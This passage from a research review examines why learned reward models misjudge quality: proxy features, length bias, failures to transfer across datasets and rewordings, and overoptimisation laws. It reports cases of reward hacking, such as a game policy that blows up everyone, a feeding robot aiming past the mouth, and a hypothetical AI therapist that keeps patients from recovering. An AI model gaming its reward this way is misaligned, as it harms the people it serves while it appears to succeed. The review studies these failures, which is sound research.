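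The test covers only four datasets, though, and connectivity tracks accuracy only loosely. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy. The margins come from learned scores because the true scores are unknown, and the test labels come from another reward model. The UltraFeedback head was trained and tested on the same kind of data, so its connectivity should be near 1, yet the estimate is 0.0009. The measure depends on the single worst-covered direction in an embedding space with thousands of dimensions, and that direction may have little to do with quality. The theorem is more convincing than this test. It implies that training the whole network, as developers usually do, can only lower connectivity, because a more flexible model can represent more reward functions that agree on the training data.

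### A rescue game and its score bar

Stuart Armstrong, who coined the term "concept extrapolation", built a small video game that shows this ambiguity. In *Humans*, people fleeing danger enter from the left of the screen, and the player must get them past obstacles and off the right side before they die. Pressing "d" makes the person furthest to the right drill through the obstacle in front. Pressing "e" makes that person explode, which clears some obstacles but also kills anyone nearby. A large frowning face then appears to show the player that this was a mistake. Each rescue lengthens a yellow score bar at the top of the screen.

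Armstrong's reward model learned from labelled clips of good play instead of comparisons, but the ambiguity is the same. It learned to recognise that a reward had occurred from the ten frames before and the ten frames after each rescue, and was nearly perfect on held-out clips. Armstrong then made artificial clips that showed only one of the two signs of a rescue. The model responded far more to a growing score bar with no rescue than to a rescue with a frozen bar.

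The bar and the rescue always appear together in good play, so the error had no effect until a policy trained on the learned reward. The frowning face that warns human players is also yellow, and it covers the score bar. The reward model scored it higher than any other event in the game, and much higher than a real rescue, so the policy learned to press "e" continually and blow up everyone.

Armstrong next automated the search for the error. The system collected about 800 high-scoring images from the policy's play and a similar number from the training clips, half of each from early levels and half from later ones, and trained a classifier to tell the two sources apart. The classifier separated them in its first pass through the data, faster than it could separate early levels from later ones. Such a difference can signal an error but doesn't prove one, because the policy might have found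 a clever new way to rescue people. The system then trained a second reward model on the original clips plus the policy's high-scoring images, now labelled as unrewarding. The policy for this corrected reward pressed "d" all the time, which is close to the best possible play, and its high-scoring images resembled the training clips.

The system still could not determine which of its two rewards was right. Policies that maximised whichever of the two rewards was lower saved almost everyone. Training on an equal mixture of the two was unstable, and a mixture weighted towards the original reward was disastrous.

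Armstrong describes the corrected reward as very close to the true one. A reader who reran the game with modified code disputed this in a forum comment, which is informal but relevant evidence. The reader tested each reward model on clips where only the bar moved and on clips where someone was rescued while the bar stayed frozen. A model that had learned the concept of rescue should respond only to the second kind. The correction barely changed the response to the bar alone (0.578 before, 0.597 after), and the response to a rescue with a frozen bar stayed near zero. This held for every number of negative examples up to 720. The reader attributes this to the negative examples coming from actual play, where a rescue never happens without the bar moving, so they could remove the exploit but not teach the concept of rescue.

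The reader then edited frames of real rescues so that the bar stayed frozen, and labelled them as rewarding. As few as 40 of these examples raised the model's response to such rescues above zero. They also cut its response to the bar alone from 0.516 to 0.191 on levels it had not seen, although no clips of the bar alone had a negative label. These counterfactual examples supply a comparison missing from ordinary play, but someone has to know which two features to separate.

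Both results can be true. In every situation the game can produce, a reward that tracks the bar and not the frowning face is nearly as good as one that tracks rescues. The original model seems to have learned mostly a proxy feature, since the face triggered a high score in every training run. The explosion triggered a high score in only some runs, as one would expect of a local fit.

### Causal confusion in robot tasks

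Armstrong's example involves one exploit and one small network. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the same failure more systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Causal confusion means relying on a feature that correlates with the reward but does not cause it. For each of three tasks, they trained small networks on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot movements, which a program labelled using a known true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

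| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the poor policy trained on it above the good policy, so the failure came from the reward rather than the policy training. In the feeding task, for example, it gave the poor policy 277 points and the good one 124, while their true rewards were −27 and 129.

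For the feeding robot, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. The spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the training data had few examples of the reward falling once the spoon passed the mouth. The reward model learned the signed difference in position instead of its absolute value. The learned reward kept increasing as the spoon passed the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

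In the reaching task, the reward model correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data. It also gave a slight bonus for speed, because speed was weakly correlated with high reward in training. The policy folded its arm and spun so fast that this bonus outweighed everything else. In both failures, the reward model extrapolated a proxy feature in a consistent direction.

When Tien and colleagues added irrelevant inputs such as joint velocities to the reaching task, performance fell almost linearly. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the confusion involved a relevant one. Noisy labels made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. On the states in the training data, the rewards learned from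 noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels, but they were further from it on the states the policies went on to visit.

In the scratching task, the only remedy that worked was giving the network an extra input that recorded whether a scratch had happened. The others tested, including more data, larger networks and perfect labels, all failed. The network already had the information needed to compute this input but did not learn to do so. These networks started from random weights, whereas a reward model built on a language model may already have features of this kind. The results are therefore better evidence of what comparisons alone fail to determine than of how often large reward models fail.

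Later work calls the problem "reward confusion". *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects it to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, as when CoinRun agents ran to the right instead of to the coin.

### Answer length

In language models, length is the most studied example of correlated features. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the problem to preference datasets, where longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones, citing work that Singhal and colleagues first released in 2023. The formula for the recovered score implies that a reward model that fits such data well must reward length or something correlated with it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites the same work for the finding that reward models often give long responses high scores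 whether or not they are helpful. It also lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as features that can raise a score.

How strongly a model relies on length also depends on its capacity. Rafailov and colleagues trained implicit reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of summaries, then used linear regression to predict the models' scores on new prompts from length. Length explained much more of the variation in scores for the smallest model than for the two larger ones. It also explained more when a stronger KL penalty kept a model closer to its starting point. They hypothesise that a model extrapolates more strongly from simple features when its capacity is limited, whether by its size or by the KL penalty.

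This supports the proxy reading for small models, since separate local fits would not produce scores that follow one straight line. But the evidence is only a correlation. Longer summaries may contain more of what readers want, and the regression cannot separate length from content. Fein and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues that similarly explains length bias by a response's desirability and information density, not by a simple spurious correlation.

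Current reward models no longer all prefer long answers. Several recent ones penalised padding in the school mathematics test described earlier, and Fein and colleagues believe that curating data against length bias can create the opposite bias. They cite another 2025 study, by Bu and colleagues, which found that existing corrections often go too far. The older model that favoured padding also differs from the recent ones in architecture and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. But it fits the theory that changing which responses win changes the weight on length, and can even reverse its sign, without teaching the model that length is irrelevant to correctness.

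Fein and colleagues found that five reward models put weight on confident tone as well as on correctness, much as in the example of the two weights. They tested this by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to factual and reasoning questions. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the hedge was on the correct answer instead, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

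According to Lamparth and colleagues, current reward models rely on several such features at once, including agreement with the user and invented supporting details, and each carries some real information about quality. That makes them hard to separate with ordinary comparisons. Replacing comparisons with written checklists does not necessarily help. In one set of checklists they cite, 90.2% of the weight was on items that gave credit for including something, and longer answers satisfied more of them.

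### Means and ends

In all these cases, the right comparisons could in principle have separated the concept from the proxy. A different problem arises when people's choices don't mean what the reward model assumes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second, but her choice is the same in both.

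Standard reward learning can confuse reward with value because it assumes that someone choosing between two clips of behaviour compares only the total reward within each clip. People probably also consider where each clip leads. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward that a good policy can expect from there onwards. Marklund and colleagues assume that people choose by the reward in the clip plus the value of its final state. They prove that if the clips are single steps from the same starting point and the comparisons link all states, the standard method recovers the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. This happens even with unlimited data, and better coverage cannot fix it, because the method fits the choices correctly but attributes them entirely to reward within the clips.

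Rewarding a useful intermediate step can be disastrous, as Marklund and colleagues show with an example that has three states. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward and returns to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the wait averages 98 steps. A full cycle then takes 100 steps and earns 0.99 points per step. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is +5 instead of −1, completing the cycle earns 1.05 points per step by the learned reward, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

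The failure can occur only when the agent cannot reach the goal often and can remain at a stepping stone towards it. Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts of good therapy. Patients begin by resisting a compulsion for a minute and build up to longer periods. If the reward model gave reward for the first step in itself, a therapist could earn more by repeating that step forever, since a cured patient would stop coming and the reward would end.

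The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires. The mechanism also applies less directly to a reward model that scores one finished answer, because the policy cannot collect the same score again by staying in the same state. It is a greater concern for systems that act over many steps or hold long conversations.

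## Do reward models judge correctly on unfamiliar data and harder tasks?

Several scoring rules often fit the same training comparisons, and testing a reward model on unfamiliar data can help show which rule it has learned. This data may differ from the training data in prompts and writing style, in what people want from a response, or in task difficulty.

If a reward model has learned a structured concept of quality, rewording two responses without changing their meaning should not change which one it prefers. A prompt that asks for a different style should change its preference, because following the prompt is part of being helpful. Harder tasks should reduce its accuracy only slightly, as long as it can still follow the solution.

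### From one preference dataset to another

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same general aim. Three of the datasets concern helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They mainly study weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use this setup to simulate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

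Le and colleagues trained a small "teacher" model on the correct labels for half of a dataset, then had it label the other half with probabilities. They trained a larger "student" model only on those probabilities. The teacher and student had 1 and 8 billion parameters in the Llama pair, and 1.7 and 8 billion in the Qwen pair. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on correct labels.

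The raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on held-out pairs from the source dataset. The out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on a dataset that neither model trained on. The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost on the source. An older measure, which can be badly misleading, divides the student's gain by the gain from training the larger model on correct labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen teacher scored 87.97%, the larger model with correct labels 88.05%, and one student 89.20%. The student's gain of 1.23 points was therefore over 1,500% of the 0.08-point gain from correct labels. On Anthropic Harmless, the same student did slightly worse than its teacher.

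When a stronger model learns from a weaker teacher's labels, its improvement over the teacher mostly carries over to unseen datasets. In Le and colleagues' experiments, students trained with the simplest method beat their teachers on 22 of the 24 combinations of model family, source dataset and unseen dataset. Their average gain was larger on unseen datasets (2.4 points) than on the source (1.2 points). Le and colleagues conclude that success on the source dataset can hide failure elsewhere, and some of their results fit this description, but they are exceptions. For example, one Llama student beat its teacher by 3.1 points on Anthropic Harmless, the dataset both had trained on, but only matched it on RAIL.

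The level of accuracy is a bigger problem. On unseen datasets, the students scored on average 6.4 points below a model trained on the correct labels of the dataset in question. Weak labels account for only about 1.2 of those points. The other 5.2 remain when the labels on the source dataset are correct too, so they reflect the difficulty of moving between datasets. The results for the larger Llama model with correct labels show how uneven this difficulty is:

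| Training data | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | Anthropic Helpful 61.0%, UltraFeedback 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | HelpSteer3 67.8%, UltraFeedback 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | HelpSteer3 71.3%, Anthropic Helpful 64.7% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | PKU-SafeRLHF 92.6%, RAIL 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | Anthropic Harmless 64.9%, RAIL 81.2% |
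| RAIL | 91.1% | Anthropic Harmless 70.2%, PKU-SafeRLHF 96.5% |

Across both model families, the average shortfall from changing datasets was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the models trained on RAIL beat the models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. This is hard to explain with a piecewise fit, since local approximations near the RAIL data should not work better on PKU-SafeRLHF than approximations near its own data, so the models must have learned something more general.

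The result could still reflect a proxy feature shared across the datasets. The preferred response is usually the shorter one in all three harmlessness datasets, but always choosing the shorter response would be correct for only about 62% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. A rule that favoured refusals might do much better, and the experiment cannot distinguish such a rule from a concept of harm.

Helpfulness transferred less well, although accuracy stayed above chance everywhere. Transfer was worst from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, where the larger Qwen model scored 58.4% after training on correct labels. Its 1.7-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.4%, so neither a larger model nor more correct labels fixed the poor transfer.

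Some of this loss may be legitimate disagreement, because a reward model that had learned exactly what one group of judges wanted would still disagree with another group wherever their standards differed. People labelled HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful under different instructions, while GPT-4 judged UltraFeedback. The preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues point out that prompts, styles, judges and labelling rules all change at once in their tests, so no single factor explains the losses. Their proposed remedy, which keeps the network's internal states close to their pretrained values, recovered only part of the loss.

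The losses also affect response selection. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for one trained on HelpSteer3 and 44.2% for one trained on Anthropic Helpful. Random choice would give 25%.

### The same meaning in different words

A cleaner test changes only the wording and keeps the judges and the meaning fixed. Razin and colleagues used it to find out why implicit reward models, which score a response by its probability under a language model, often generalise worse than standard reward models, which have a reward head.

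In their simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that expressed agreement, which they labelled as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases of the same responses, the standard models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The implicit models had learned to prefer certain words, and that preference reversed when the words changed.

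The explanation comes from what a single training step does to the score of a response outside the training data. Suppose the network's internal states are fixed and only the final layer learns. Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the states at the end of the preferred and rejected training responses, and h_new for the state at the end of the new response. In a standard reward model,

change in the new score ∝ h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻).

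A new response's score rises if its state aligns better with the preferred response's state than with the rejected one's. Pretraining tends to give texts with similar meanings similar states, so a paraphrase of the preferred response can rise in score even if the two share no words.

In an implicit reward model, the change in reward is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient. For the preferred response, the coefficient is positive if the tokens match and likely to be negative if they differ but each would have been plausible in the other's place. Expressions used in more similar ways compete more directly for probability. For example, if training raises the probability of "yes" as the first word of an answer, other first words, possibly including "certainly", must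 lose some, because the probabilities add up to 1.

Razin and colleagues also proved an extreme version of this result for one-token responses. An implicit reward model's accuracy on tokens absent from the training data stays at exactly 50% however long it trains. A standard reward model eventually ranks a pair correctly whenever the widest-margin straight boundary between the internal states of the training examples would do so. The proof assumes these internal states are fixed, but the prediction also held in experiments that trained the whole network.

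They then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters as both kinds of reward model, on either general chat data (UltraFeedback) or mathematics data (RewardMATH). To test rewording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback responses or translate them into French or Spanish. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Standard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
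| Chat | Chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, held out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The standard chat models lost almost 9 points when only the wording or language changed. A model that had learned a structured concept should lose nothing, unless GPT-4.1 also removed real differences in quality by tidying up clumsy responses, which is possible. The standard mathematics models still did well on a different mathematics benchmark, but fell to chance on chat and code. A general concept of a good answer should have kept them above chance there, so this result favours narrower learning.

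Implicit reward models generalise worse than standard ones to rewording and held-out chat. But after training on chat, they judged mathematics and code better than the standard models did, by about 10 points, so the common summary that they generalise worse does not hold for a change of subject. Razin and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

Razin and colleagues did rule out some other explanations for implicit reward models' weakness under rewording. One was that, because an implicit reward model's scores are tied to what it writes, it has to learn to produce correct answers, which is harder than recognizing them. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. In new networks, implicit reward models told valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy,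 slightly better than the standard models' 98.0%, yet failed to generate a single valid cycle. A proof shows that a model can score every correct answer δ points above every wrong one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β), so a probability that starts out tiny can stay tiny.

Implicit reward models also differ from standard ones in two smaller ways. They use the network's state at every token, and they subtract a reference model's log-probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that the gap remained when they trained standard models on the states at every token and implicit models without a reference model. They also found that a simple generative reward model, which scores a response by its probability of answering "Yes" when asked if the response is good, behaved like the standard kind.

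### Requests for a different style

The tests above mostly assume that one response is better for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead tests whether a reward model changes its choice when the prompt calls for a different kind of response. The benchmark has 1,097 cases in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each original prompt, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote a new prompt to suit each one. In a case about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. In mathematics and code, Zhou and Li checked that the responses were correct, so they differ only in style.

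The best of the 24 models, Qwen3-235B, picked the right response out of four 49.27% of the time, where chance is 25%. It is a general language model with 235 billion parameters, and it ranked all four responses at once. The best trained reward model, which has 8 billion parameters and a reward head, scored almost the same, at 49.16%, and ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly.

These figures are more informative than most benchmark scores because every response is the right answer to one of the four prompts and the wrong answer to the other three. A model that always chose the longest response, or had any other fixed preference, would score exactly 25%, and exactly 50% on pairs. The leading models clearly respond to the request, but a score of about 49% is roughly what a model would get by following the request a third of the time and otherwise choosing by a fixed preference.

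This could mean that the models lack a concept, or that they were trained for a different target. Reward models learn from comparisons that reflect their labellers' taste, so they shouldn't be expected to guess someone else's. This can account for failures to transfer between datasets, where nothing in the prompt reveals whose standards apply. It is a much weaker explanation here, because the prompt describes what the user needs, and any reasonable concept of helpfulness takes that into account. Models may learn little about this from ordinary preference data, which rarely includes the same responses winning under one prompt and losing under another.

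The labels are also open to doubt, because they come from how Zhou and Li built the cases, not from users' choices. Two language models reviewed the cases, a third model settled disagreements, and people inspected a fifth of the cases. If two responses suit a prompt almost equally well, even a perfect judge will sometimes miss the intended one. The best trained reward model scored lowest on reasoning, at 42.0%, and Zhou and Li suspect that mathematical and coding answers leave less room for differences in style. Some of the shortfall from 100% must therefore come from the test rather than the models.

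The paraphrased prompts avoid most of this uncertainty because they test only whether a model's rankings are consistent. The best trained reward model ranked all four responses in the same order under all three wordings in 58.0% of cases. Some of the changes may be harmless swaps among the three unsuitable responses, but a model with a stable concept of the requested style should not reorder responses so often. This sensitivity to wording looks more like a piecewise fit than a fixed proxy feature, which would give the same order every time.

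Some models did worse than chance. A 7-billion-parameter language model that rated each response separately got 43.8% of pairs right. It probably gave both responses in many pairs the same rating, which this benchmark counts as an error, so the low score is weak evidence that its ratings favor worse responses.

### From easy problems to hard ones

To supervise systems that solve problems beyond human ability, people will need reward models that can judge harder work than any they trained on. The best-known early evidence that reward models can do this comes from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The study used MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and trained reward models only on solutions to levels 1 to 3. Some of the models judged whole solutions, some judged each step, and some did both. The language models that wrote the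 solutions were weak by 2026 standards, and so were their scores, but the question of whether reward models transfer to harder problems is the same.

The reward models were useful on levels 4 and 5. Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, added up the reward model's scores for all the solutions that reached the same answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. This beat a majority vote, and by more on the hard problems than on the easy ones. A structured concept could explain the result, because a hard solution consists largely of steps that also occur in easy ones, and an invalid step is invalid in either. Choosing the highest-scoring solution worked less well, which suggests that the highest scores were less reliable than the totals.

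The pattern also appeared in programming, where a reward model trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. With a 34-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%, and the share of competition-level problems from 0% to 3%.

The results from reinforcement learning are much weaker. With one training set, accuracy on the hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9% when the reward model scored problems of all levels. With another, it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. But training on easy problems alone, with an answer key instead of a reward model, already gave 14.1% and 15.3%. There were 262 hard problems, so using the reward model led to two more correct answers in each case. A different training algorithm that also used the reward model on hard problems reduced accuracy to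 10.7%. The good evidence for transfer to harder problems therefore comes from selecting among solutions.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that earlier work, including that of Sun and colleagues, may have overestimated this kind of transfer. They measured difficulty with a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

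P(correct) = σ(ability of j − difficulty of i).

They fitted this formula to the published results of thousands of language models on six datasets, then divided each dataset into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They trained seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the test group became easier or harder than the training group, and when the difference was large, the models sometimes did worse than before training.

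Kordi and colleagues tested language models that answer questions, not reward models that judge answers. Sun and colleagues had found that the ability to judge answers transfers to harder problems better than the ability to solve them, so the two sets of results are compatible.

A more serious criticism is that earlier work measured difficulty for people, which often differs from difficulty for language models. In MATH, the number of steps in a solution barely correlates with difficulty for models (−0.08). Levels 1 to 3 may therefore have included many problems that were hard for a reward model, which would make the jump to levels 4 and 5 smaller than it looked. A better test would sort the problems by difficulty for models and train reward models on only the easiest tenth.

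### Judges that reason before they score

A standard reward model computes its score in one pass through the network, while a generative judge can first work through the problem in writing. This should help most where memorised patterns stop working. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) tested this idea on critics, which are closely related to reward models.

A critic predicts future reward by estimating, from a partly finished solution, the chance that a particular policy will go on to reach the right answer. The same half-finished proof might score 0.9 with a strong solver and 0.2 with a weak one. A critic's accuracy therefore depends on the solver as well as the solution, so it is only indirect evidence about judgements of quality. GPT-5, for example, was a poor critic without special training, with a mean squared error of 0.129, against 0.051 for a trained critic with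 8 billion parameters.

The standard critics produced a number directly, while the generative critics wrote out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Shan and colleagues trained both on problems from the DeepScaleR collection, then compared their errors on other mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Test problems | Standard critic's error | Generative critic's error | Reduction |
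|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (familiar) | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20.3% |
| MATH500 (easier) | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39.3% |
| AIME24 (harder) | 0.052 | 0.025 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's advantage more than doubled on the least familiar problems. This fits Shan and colleagues' view that it had learned more transferable patterns. However, the percentages are hard to compare because both critics had smaller errors on AIME24 than on the familiar problems, probably because the policy fails at most AIME problems and a low guess is usually about right. The generative critic also had extra help from its prompt, which stated the policy's size and average success rate. Removing this information raised its error on familiar problems only from 0.051 to 0.058, but the information could matter more where success is much rarer or more common than in training.

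Another result supports the idea that the written reasoning itself helps. Standard critics had similar errors at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and these errors varied widely between training runs. Generative critics improved with size and varied less. Shan and colleagues connect this with a theoretical limit on how many steps a network of fixed depth can carry out in sequence. Writing out intermediate results allows more steps.

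However, reasoning cannot supply missing facts. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of answers, each about 600 tokens long, to questions drawn from Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical texts. A language model wrote one answer with access to the source document and the other without it, and the test counts the first as better. Four trained judges, one with a reward head and three generative, averaged between 49% and 54%, where chance is 50%. One of the generative judges, RRM-7B, scored 54.3% on this test and 78.5% on the general benchmark RewardBench.

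These judges may have a concept of factual accuracy even though they perform near chance. A person who understands the concept would also have to guess between two plausible accounts of an unfamiliar drug. In the experiment on factual questions by Kang, Wallace and colleagues, scores likewise stopped depending on correctness once the questions went beyond what the base model knew.

Scores well below chance need a different explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1, a general language model, chose the intended answer in only 33% of the medical pairs and the answer written without the document in the rest. It may have chosen those answers for some other feature, such as seeming more confident or complete. Some labels may also be wrong, because an answer written with the document is not always better.

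Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to look up evidence with external tools, and it scored 91.3%. But its training pairs were made by the same procedure as the test pairs. Another generative judge, trained on the same training pairs without tools, improved from 54.2% to 68.0%. The training examples are unlikely to have contained the facts needed for new questions, so that judge had probably learned to recognise the style of answers written from a document. Some of the tool-using judge's success may come from the same cue.

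Generative judges can also be less stable. On RMGAP, Qwen3-235B matched the best trained reward model in accuracy but gave the same ranking under all three wordings of a request in only 16.3% of cases, compared with 58.0% for the reward model. Asking a model to rank four responses at once is especially fragile, and rating them separately raised Qwen3-235B's figure to 40.0% but lowered its accuracy.

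### Which shifts do reward models survive?

Reward models judge most accurately when the features of a good answer are visible in the text and mean the same as they did in training. This was true of new mathematics benchmarks, of selecting solutions to harder problems, and of most transfers between harmlessness datasets. Standard reward models lost some accuracy on reworded text and on different helpfulness datasets, but stayed well above chance in most cases. Their judgments reflected requests for a particular style only part of the time. Accuracy fell to about chance when models trained on mathematics were tested on chat, and when long answers depended on facts the judge lacked.

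When reward models score near chance, a piecewise fit or a simple lack of knowledge explains the failure better than a strong proxy feature does. The clearest proxy failure is the implicit reward models' score of 2% on paraphrases. The successes are harder to interpret, because few of these tests deliberately include cases where a likely proxy favours the worse response. A reward model that had learned to favour refusals, or responses that look like careful derivations, could pass many of the tests.

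## What happens to true quality when a system is optimised against a reward model?

Optimising a system against a reward model is a more severe test of the reward model than a transfer test. A transfer test uses responses chosen without regard to their scores. Optimisation searches for the highest-scoring responses, so it tends to find those that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward model scores responses correctly, except that it gives one in a thousand a very high score it doesn't deserve. Two responses picked at random include one of these about 0.2% of the time, so the error barely affects pairwise accuracy. But a sample of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one, in which case best-of-n selects one. With 10,000 responses, this is almost certain.

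Best-of-n can only select responses that the starting model already writes, however rarely, but reinforcement learning can make rare responses common and then search further from there. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a high score usually goes with real quality early in training, but stronger optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

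### An experiment with a gold model

Measuring true quality requires judgements of a very large number of responses, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model instead. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair always counted as preferred. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

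They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). In most PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

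One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score for a single question can change erratically as the number of answers grows, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model also scored the pothole answer above the sponge, which shows a limit of using it to measure true quality.

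### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. They found that two simple formulas fit the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. In both formulas, α sets the size of the early gains and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes them. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of optimisation.

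The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at

d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β e^(α/β − 1).

Under best-of-n, the gain in true quality falls to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

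For best-of-n, n alone determines the KL divergence if no two responses tie. Let u be the share of the starting model's responses that score below the selected one. For a single random response, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of n, its density is n u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(n u^(n−1)) under that density, and since ln u averages −1/n,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

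For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, and for n = 60,000 it gives 11.00 − 1.00 = 10.00 nats. Taking sixty times as many samples increases d only from 2.43 to 3.16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, selection changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

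With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. At that peak, the gold reward is one standard deviation above its starting value. It would return to its starting value at 16 nats, after about 24 million samples. Best-of-n with a few hundred samples may therefore never reach the worst of the decline.

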